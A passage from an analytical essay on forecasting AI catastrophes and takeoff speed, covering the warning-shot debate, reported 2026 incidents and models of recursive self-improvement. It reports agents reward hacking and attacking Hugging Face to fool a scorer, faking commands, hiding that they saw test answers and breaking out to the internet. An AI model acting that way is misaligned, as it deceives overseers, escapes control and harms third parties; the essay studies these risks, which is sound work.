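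The $270 million loss depends on how many customers a provider has, so no curve fitted to the ordinary years would predict it. An insurer can estimate the loss by counting those customers, and can adjust for the likelihood that some would escape because they use a different version of the model or have their own safeguards. If only a tenth of the customers failed, the loss would still be $27 million, three times that of an ordinary year.

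Insurers currently have trouble making this count. Trout and colleagues report that most of the exposure is in existing policies that don't mention AI. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at model providers, and to track how much of their business depends on each provider.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from insurers' public documents in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Insurance relies on losses being largely independent, so that when one customer has a bad year, most others don't. The paper quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects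 many companies at once.

The reaction to a large loss can be a separate cause of damage, with its own scale. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this with the collapse of terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. A tail fitted to direct losses would leave out most of the cost of such a catastrophe.

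### The dispute over warning shots

A system that waits to act until it can succeed would be harder to anticipate than a faulty supplier, because developers could not estimate the potential harm by counting customers, as they could with a supplier. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about whether such systems would first produce a warning shot, a limited harm that reveals the larger danger in time to prevent it.

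In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy early attempts, because it would understand that a failed attempt would get it shut down. They conclude that any disaster people survive and learn from must come from a much weaker system. They also deny that damage rises in step with ability, and give the analogy that apes partway to becoming human didn't get partway to the moon. If they are right, small disasters come from weak systems, and a record of them is almost no help in estimating the harm a superintelligence would do.

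They answer the question in the title with "Maybe", allowing that alarming incidents could happen. They can imagine a careful international project in which a system develops faster than expected and nearly escapes. But they doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might respond that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

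Critics of this argument expect AI systems' abilities to remain uneven. An agent could be an excellent hacker and still misjudge whether anyone was watching, or carry out a plan that shut down the computers running it. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months has less to gain from waiting, so it might act even when it is unlikely to succeed. AI systems may also have different goals, and many could cheat, steal or threaten people without planning to take over the world.

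Much of the disagreement depends on how long AI systems will remain strong enough to do frightening damage but too weak to win. If systems in that range made an average of one visible failed attempt a year, the chance of at least one would be 8 percent over a month and 86 percent over two years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect few useful warnings partly because they think a system in this range may not behave in clearly alarming ways. Slower progress would lengthen the period, but it wouldn't produce any failed attempts if every system chose to wait.

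Fixing visible failures makes the record harder to interpret on either view. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out its cause. Suppose 1 in 1,000 incidents comes from a dangerous hidden process, and retraining removes 95 percent of the others. Total incidents fall by about 95 percent, but the danger stays the same, and the hidden process now accounts for about 1 in 51 of the remaining incidents.

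### What the 2026 incidents say about the cause

The attack on Hugging Face did no major damage, and investigators could trace its causes. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about a third of the tasks OpenAI had set its agents were accidentally impossible, and training had taught the agents to keep trying. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face for information that might help them fool the automated scorer.

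That chain of causes could produce a much larger loss if the agents, with the same aims, attacked a hospital or a bank with weaker security. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presents the incident as a warning about utilities, financial firms and hospitals. Small and large events of this kind plausibly share a cause, so extrapolation is reasonable as long as the analyst allows for agents becoming more capable and more widely used.

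Whether the same causes could lead to a takeover is much more contentious. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects to the phrase "loss of human control" and attributes the attack to a faulty reward function on a task OpenAI had directed the system to do. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

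Scott Alexander accepts much of that description in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* but draws the opposite conclusion. He notes that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. But he thinks dangerous AI was always likely to look like this, with a system trying to succeed at its task by means its developers never intended. In his view, the faulty reward is the cause that small and large events share, and it would lead more capable systems to do more damage.

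People closer to the evidence think the attack resembled a takeover but fell short of one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. This is an impression, and she gives no scale for measuring it. Rob Wiblin introduces three lectures by Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). In Wiblin's summary, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

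That missing ambition is why the attack does little to settle the dispute over warning shots. Both sides expected incidents like it.

| Observation | If capable systems wait | If partial failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems cheat and get caught | expected | expected |
| A strong system openly tries to take control and fails | very unlikely | likely at some point |
| Incidents become rarer as systems improve | expected, and no comfort | possible, if fixes work |

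Only the middle row clearly separates the two views, and nothing in 2026 matches it. The year's incidents did escalate: in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, waves of activity on the internet in June, and attacks on other companies in July. Critics of their argument would predict a gradual sequence like this, but the argument is compatible with it too, because every system involved was far short of superintelligence.

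The evidence on concealment is mixed. Cotra's team found that agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts pretended to run one command while running another. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, and most of these attempts were easy to spot. Alexander describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed it working out how to hide this. In another case, the same model broke out to the internet and posted details of how it did so on public websites. This inconsistency fits the critics' view that the models' abilities are uneven better than the view that they are patient strategists, though one would expect it from early systems on either view.

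When large losses go unrecorded, a fitted tail looks too thin. Concealment would have this effect if the agents that do the most damage are also the best at hiding. Cotra fears that the July attack may be the last clear warning, because later groups of agents could hide their actions better.

A mild first incident is also weak evidence that the danger is mild, because most events are mild even when the tail is fat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for making this inference, which he compares to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison assumes that AI incidents will get worse, as hurricanes are known to do towards the centre, and that is part of what people dispute.

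Events in 2026 did test one prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares made in August 2025, that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to develop tools for slowing AI development, and by early September two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The prediction was wrong, but it was about how people would react, so its failure is not evidence that a more capable system would reveal itself early.

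## Judging whether AI capability advances in fat-tailed jumps

The chance of a warning shot depends partly on whether AI capability grows steadily or in sudden jumps. The economist Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy if a few large advances make up much of it, as they do when the sizes of advances have a fat tail. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed since about 2008 over how lumpy progress in AI will be.

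### Hanson's case for small advances

Robin Hanson holds that most of the value in innovation, including in computer science and AI, comes from many small improvements. Many small advances would keep the leading AI teams close together, while a single enormous one could put the team that found it far ahead of every rival. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, he gives locomotives as an example. He recalls that the best locomotives since about 1800 haven't improved perfectly smoothly, but that the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain.

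He also expects progress to be smoother when it spans a broader range of work. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that one innovation can transform a single product but makes much less difference to a nation, which combines the work of many firms. A program that plays Go is like a product, so a large jump there is not unusual, while an AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation.

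His claim about value limits the tail exponent, a. If advances follow a power law with a = 2, the largest tenth account for 32 percent of all progress. Their share is 46 percent with a = 1.5 and 81 percent with a = 1.1. If a is below 1, it approaches 100 percent as the record grows.

Some commercial data have exponents that low. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, infers an exponent of about 2/3 for the value of new drugs. He reports that royalties from American university patents and returns on high-technology start-ups are also compatible with an exponent below 1. But the shape of these tails is uncertain. In a sample of about 800 high-value patents, a lognormal fitted best, and tests on the full sample strongly rejected a power law.

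Revenue is also a poor measure of technical progress, because a slightly better drug can take most of a market. Lists of drugs and patents omit the improvements that engineers make in ordinary work, and Hanson thinks those improvements supply most of the value.

In 2016 he asked his opponents for a data set of software innovations that showed the gain from each. A reader's comment under the Overcoming Bias post gives a very small data set of this kind, for a program that had beaten the best human player of the board game Arimaa. Over a year, changes to the program added about 400 points to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A couple of changes added 80 points each, together about 40 percent of the total, and many others added little.

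Progress in language models looks lumpier in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which estimates how far better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result. At the scale of large training runs in 2023, it estimates a 3,360-fold reduction. A single change, from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for a factor of 352. Because these factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72 percent of the gain. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the transformer's share at only 20 percent, based on a factor of 7 out of about 20,000.

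The transformer's measured benefit depends on model size. At a much smaller scale, all the innovations in the 2025 paper together saved only a factor of 7.9, and the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. If it is right, the transformer was a huge advance whose benefits arrived gradually as developers trained larger models, so a few big ideas can produce smooth progress.

Many small ideas can also produce a jump. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page, describes a system that barely improves as insights accumulate, until one more takes it past a threshold. A comment under Hanson's 2018 post gives the example of the atomic bomb. The many steps towards it added nothing to the explosive yield until together they produced 22 kilotons. So even a complete list of innovations and their sizes would not show how suddenly capability will rise.

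### AlphaGo Zero and one large surprise

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself and became superhuman in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side of the debate, that one AI system could suddenly outgrow all others ("foom"). The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge and played better as a result. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky adds that he wouldn't have predicted the success of AlphaGo, an earlier version, and that he lost money betting against its rapid improvement.

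Hanson replied in 2018 that one unusually large terrorist attack, such as 9/11, or one big earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of the overall distribution, and neither should one big advance in AI. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether he is right depends on how much other evidence there is. Suppose advances have a minimum size of 1 and follow a power law with either a = 1 or a = 2. The density at size x is a × x^(−a−1), so an advance of size 100 is 50 times as probable under a = 1. But each earlier advance of typical size under a = 2 favours a = 2 by a factor of 1.21, and 50 of them together favour it by about 15,600 to 1. The table starts from even odds.

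| Earlier advances typical of a = 2 | Odds after one advance of size 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 to 1 for a = 1 |
| 10 | 7 to 1 for a = 1 |
| 20 | about even |
| 50 | 310 to 1 for a = 2 |

Hanson's reply therefore works only when the record is long, as it is for terrorism, where the estimate rests on nearly a thousand large attacks. With a record of only 50 typical advances, two advances of size 100 in a row would still leave the odds at 6 to 1 in favor of a = 2, and it would take a third to reverse them.

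Seventy years of computing have produced far more than 20 advances, but the older ones are relevant only if they come from the same process as recent ones. Someone who thinks neural networks changed how AI progresses can use only a much shorter record, so they should learn much more from AlphaGo Zero.

How people chose the example also matters. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence if they chose it because it was the largest of 1,000 advances than if it was simply the next one. The largest of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 100 if a = 2 and a nearly 100 percent chance if a = 1, so the evidence favours a = 1 by only about 10 to 1.

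A long record of modest advances doesn't rule out a separate source of large ones, though. Suppose 1 advance in 100 comes from a rare process whose sizes range from 10 to 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the rest follow a power law with a = 2. A record of 50 advances below 10 and one of 100 is about 7 times as likely under this mixture as under the power law alone. A forecaster who had given the mixture a 10 percent chance should now give it about 44 percent.

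All these calculations depend on how big an advance AlphaGo Zero was, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky measured. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky still seemed to overestimate how big a jump the original AlphaGo was. He asked whether Yudkowsky would expect neural networks to stand out on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

In making this comparison, Hanson also concedes that AI advances may have a fat tail, since terrorist attacks and earthquakes are standard examples of fat-tailed distributions. With terrorism's exponent of 1.4, about 4 percent of new records are at least ten times the previous record. *Lumpiness* asks whether the argument for a sudden leap might therefore hold even if AI is no lumpier than other fields. Small advances can supply most of the progress while giant ones remain possible. With an exponent of 2, the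 smallest 99 percent of advances supply 90 percent of all progress, but 1 in 10,000 is still more than 100 times the minimum size. Hanson doesn't rule out a sudden leap, and says only that the idea has received more attention than its importance warrants.

### Citations as a measure of lumpiness

Hanson proposed a test whose result could change his mind. If research in a field is lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be distributed much as they are in other fields.

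The expectation rests on a pattern found in 14 disciplines by *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008). They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and the results fell close to a single lognormal curve with a variance of 1.3 on the log scale. On that curve, the top 1 percent of papers get about 12 percent of citations and the top 20 percent get about 62 percent. The one computer science category had the same variance, but it contained only 704 papers, all on cybernetics and published in 1999.

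*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) found more variation in a larger check. It applied the same adjustment to papers in 184 fields and took the most-cited tenth overall. If all fields had the same distribution, about 10 percent of each field's papers should have been in this group. The share ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in paper and wood science. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, whereas chance would produce about 13 such fields. Leaving out papers with no citations, as Radicchi and colleagues did, removed much of the variation. Counting citations over three years instead of ten increased the variation, which is a problem for testing recent machine learning papers.

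Radicchi and Castellano later made the curves match better by also raising citation counts to a power estimated from the data, according to *Science of science* (2022). This weakens Hanson's case if the power differs between fields, because raising counts to a power makes the tail fatter or thinner, while dividing by an average doesn't change the tail's shape. The adjustment could therefore remove the differences he wants to detect.

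Newer data suggest that citations are more unequal in AI, though they don't quite test his prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that the top 20 percent of AI papers across the sciences get about 80 percent of citations and the top half get 95 percent, a more unequal split than for other papers. A lognormal with a variance of 2.8 would produce both figures and give the top 1 percent of papers about 26 percent of citations, roughly twice their share on the 2008 curve. But many of these papers apply AI to other sciences instead of advancing it, and the two studies may treat uncited papers differently.

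*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the most cited papers in machine learning and computer vision have far more citations than those in most other AI subfields. The paper that introduced the transformer has over 20,000, while the maximum in web search and information retrieval is around 150. These are raw counts, so they don't show whether citations in machine learning are more concentrated in a few papers or the field just has more people writing papers.

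Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which makes citations unequal regardless of how large the advances are. Hanson acknowledges that citations might instead follow a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly or enormously better than the next. He thinks this is unlikely, and suggests also looking at the value of patents.

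### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It expresses each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new technology reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. A jump is "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

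| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 39 |
| Robust | 20 | 14 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) lists the ten events that caused the 14 largest robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a family of superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend. Most progress in these data therefore came from smaller advances, as Hanson argues, but 12 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of this size.

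Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It treats its results as a loose upper bound.

The numbers in the table would also give a misleading tail exponent. If 39 of the 88 jumps above 10 years also exceed 100 years, a power law would have a = 0.35, which means a fatter tail than almost any estimate for wars. Much of this comes from measuring jumps in years of progress at the past rate. When a trend has barely moved for centuries, that rate is close to zero, and dividing by it turns a moderate gain into thousands of years.

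Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes large jumps look small in fast-moving fields. A 100-year jump is a sevenfold gain for a technology that improves by 2 percent a year, but a gain of about 10^30 times for one that doubles every year. At that faster rate, a tenfold gain counts as little more than three years. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, had no jump above ten years. This is weak evidence of smooth progress, especially for the contest, which had only two years of earlier results.

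The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect a trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. A hyperbolic trend, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, fits the earlier data better, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of it. Nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years, so a huge jump in a record needn't lead to further progress.

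Several jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew about as fast as the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before one could fly that far, and the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the liners' record. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump when missiles became able to cross oceans.

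Grace also found that, of 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had one at about the same time as a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a large advance is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if it provides little evidence about the distribution of advances. Grace leaves that distribution as an open question because the project looked for large steps and didn't measure the small ones.

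### How the choice of scale creates and hides jumps

Recent AI results show large jumps on one measure and steady progress on another. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30.2 percent in late July and 62.7 percent in early September. The second increase was slightly larger in percentage points, but the first was much larger as a ratio.

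| Scale | March to July | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 30 | 33 |
| Factor by which the score rose | 60 | 2.1 |
| Factor by which the shortfall from 100% fell | 1.4 | 1.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so the score is comparable with the earlier ones. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness cut the shortfall by a factor of more than 370, far more than either increase in the table.

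Steady improvement can also produce sudden jumps in scores on a test that requires many correct steps. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 12 percent of tasks. At 95 percent reliability it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. A user who needs finished tasks would experience a real jump, although reliability on each step improved gradually.

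Whether the tail is fat can even depend on the scale. Suppose each advance multiplies performance by some factor, and the natural logarithms of these factors follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The logarithms are thin-tailed, but the factors follow a power law with a = 1/m. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the tail is fat if one records a tenfold improvement as 10 and the other records it as 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

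The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen much more smoothly than scores on ARC-AGI-3. In the 2026 table from Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, each record-setting model beat the previous one by between 0.3 and about 6 points, while the trend was about 14 points a year. The largest step therefore equals about five months of average progress, and the smallest about a week.

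That range doesn't show whether the tail is fat, because the largest of ten steps would quite often be 20 times the smallest under either an exponential or a power law with a = 1. The size of the steps also depends on when companies release models. A company that waits six months to release a model combines many small improvements into one large step, while one that releases often splits a large improvement into several small steps.

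Hanson's original concern was that one team could leap far ahead of the rest. The most useful measure of such a lead is the time rivals would need to catch up. A six-point step gives a lead of about five months if competitors keep to the trend, and less if they were already close to releasing something similar. Epoch can test only the models that companies make available, so a laboratory's private lead could be longer.

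## Judging what past progress says about sudden self-improvement

A forecast from a tail fitted to the record of past advances assumes that the same process will produce the next one. Human researchers produced nearly all the advances on record. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. This would change the process, and could do so even if no single advance were unusually large.

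The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's timeline of the contest, reproduced in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, has 82 steps that together made training 33 times as fast, so the average step was an improvement of 4.4 percent. If AI agents had found the same improvements in a tenth of the time, progress would have been ten times as fast, but the sizes of the steps, and any tail fitted to them, would have been the same.

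In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recounts a similar argument that Yudkowsky has made about computer hardware. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The historical pace reflects the work of researchers thinking at human speed. Alexander adds that at such speeds something other than thinking would limit progress.

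### Fast growth without a jump

A discontinuous jump skips the levels in between. Fast continuous growth passes through all of them but may spend very little time at each. A simple model shows how growth can become fast without a jump:

dI/dt = I^β

I is the capability of AI systems, starting at 1. The exponent β measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. When capability quadruples, progress becomes twice as fast if β = 0.5, four times as fast if β = 1, and eight times as fast if β = 1.5. Reaching capability X takes (X^(1−β) − 1)/(1 − β) years, or ln X years if β = 1.

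| β | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 61 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

With β = 1.5, capability takes 1.8 years to reach 100 and another 50 days to reach 1,000. Someone who measured it once a year would see a jump, even though the growth is smooth.

Early data barely separate the three cases. After six months, capability is 1.56, 1.65 or 1.78, so a measurement error of 10 percent could hide the difference. Uncertainty about the starting speed makes the cases even harder to tell apart, because growth with β = 0.5 that starts 14 percent faster also reaches 1.65 after six months. By 1.9 years, capability is 3.8, 6.7 or 400, so uncertainty about β alone leaves a range of about a hundredfold, even though the early records are nearly identical.

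β depends on the scale of measurement, as the fatness of a tail does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly (β = 0) while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially (β = 1).

### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for computing power, experiments or data, any of which could run short. It also keeps β fixed, though useful ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. This can be hard to see in past growth, since progress that stays exponential only because the number of researchers keeps rising looks like β = 1. Such progress would slow down if the number stopped rising.

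The model also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can do research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and proves that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

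With β = 1.5, capability in the continuous model reaches infinity after two years. If the same feedback instead operates in half-year steps, each adding half a year's growth at the current speed, capability is only 8.8 after two years. It passes 1,000 after four years, compared with 1.9 years in the continuous model. Growth is still faster than exponential, because each step multiplies capability by more than the one before, and the eighth multiplies it by 11.

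In a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, AI systems design the computers that they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The pattern fails once some step, such as building a chip factory, can't get any shorter.

### Yudkowsky: feedback should fade or run away

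Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that when a process that is good at improving other processes is applied to itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. He later compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001.

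The analogy supports a threshold better than a sudden change. After 100 generations, one neutron has become 0.90 neutrons in the first case and 1.11 in the second. The gap becomes huge only after thousands of generations, which take very little time in a reactor. If a generation of AI systems takes a month, 100 generations take more than eight years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires either a growth factor per generation well above 1 or much shorter generations.

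Alexander doubts that the analogy works at all. Neutrons get lost, but an AI system that has improved itself doesn't lose the improvement, so he thinks any system that can keep improving is past the threshold in some sense. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, supplies the missing source of loss, which is that research gets harder. He defines a reproduction number:

R = χ × a / σ

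Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how fast further research gets harder. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a = 0.3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, for example, R is 0.75. If better review procedures raised χ to 0.8, R would be 1.2, even though no model had become more capable.

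In Burtsev's model, crossing the threshold of R = 1 is hard to notice. However much research is under way, a small gain can't grow faster than ln(R) divided by the length of the cycle. With a half-year cycle, it takes at least 3.6 years to double if R = 1.1, but could double in six months if R = 2. Rapid progress doesn't prove that R exceeds 1, because more money and researchers can speed up progress without changing R. R can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

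Yudkowsky would expect human researchers to make small advances before the threshold, so a history of such advances is hardly evidence against him. The computer industry is a better test. A commenter on his Overcoming Bias post objected that computers had helped design better computers for decades, and that this feedback loop had neither died out nor exploded. But people still did most of the thinking, and the industry needed ever more researchers to maintain its pace. The feedback looks too weak to have sustained itself without this growing human effort.

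### Hanson: improvement comes from many teams

Hanson argues mainly against what he calls a local explosion, in which one small team finds a powerful set of innovations and its AI overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage with 15 arguments against this. The passage argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are less conclusive than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

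Past advances are most relevant to this position. If no team has gained much from a single discovery, that is a reason to doubt that one soon will, but the whole field could still accelerate. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

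A team can also gain a large lead through small advances. Suppose two teams follow the same smooth curve, with one six months behind. If β = 1, the leader is always 1.65 times as capable as its rival. If β = 1.5, it is 4 times as capable after 1.5 years and 36 times as capable after 1.9 years, even though its rival makes every discovery six months later. Hanson's evidence would apply here only if ideas and tools spread fast enough to keep the delay short.

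### Christiano: weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, so growth should speed up visibly. He forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when Scott Alexander described the debate.

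The forecast allows very rapid growth. If world output followed the simple model, each doubling would take 2^(1−β) times as long as the one before. A four-year doubling would come first for any β between 1 and 3.

| β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years from the start of the four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 |
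| 3 | 25% | 4 |

Christiano can therefore be right about the order of events even if the world is heading for runaway growth. He predicts a period of warning, which is shorter when the feedback is stronger.

Yudkowsky replies that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. He also thinks the warning might not show up in economic output, because regulation can delay useful products and a deceptive AI system could hide its abilities. His main historical example is the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors, which brought much larger changes than similar growth in brain size had brought earlier. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so it could leave large, easy gains untouched. He argues that AI companies are looking for useful abilities and should find such gains sooner.

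Alexander mostly sides with Christiano, because AI tools were already helping researchers a little. A sudden takeoff would require better tools to add almost nothing for a long time and then a huge amount, and he sees no specific evidence for that pattern. An AI system that went from contributing almost nothing to doing most of the research within one generation would be evidence against Christiano. If AI instead took over more and more research for years without progress speeding up, that would suggest the feedback was weak.

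### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic has begun to publish one such record. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

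These shares don't measure speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its Risk Report that month that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The shares are compatible with that speed-up. If Claude's 26 percent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made another 64 percent of the work 1.5 times as fast, research would be 1.9 times as fast. Both calculations treat the shares as shares of time and assume that tasks are done one after another.

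The slowest remaining step then limits the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. In Burtsev's terms, this lowers χ. The constraint could remain for years, or one improvement in automated review could remove it.

The index is hard to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also has an interest in a high figure, which advertises Claude and supports the case for slowing AI development. Its chief executive had called for a slowdown only days before, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude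 drives over 25% of its research and development*. In the Risk Report, Anthropic may have the opposite incentive, since a lower estimate of acceleration makes it easier to justify continuing.

OpenAI's figures show rapid growth in its researchers' spending on AI, but they don't measure what that spending achieves. Willison (2026), a programmer, describes on his blog a company chart in which the median researcher's AI spending rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that spending rose steeply from late July because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The increase could reflect more useful work or just a model that costs more to run.

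Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that some researchers think AI agents have so far found mainly the easy improvements. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models started from a version that was already highly optimised, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easiest gains, but a self-sustaining loop would also have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones ran out.

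### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the feedback into parts that companies could measure. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. As in the simple model, the answer is yes if an exponent exceeds 1 or, equivalently, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

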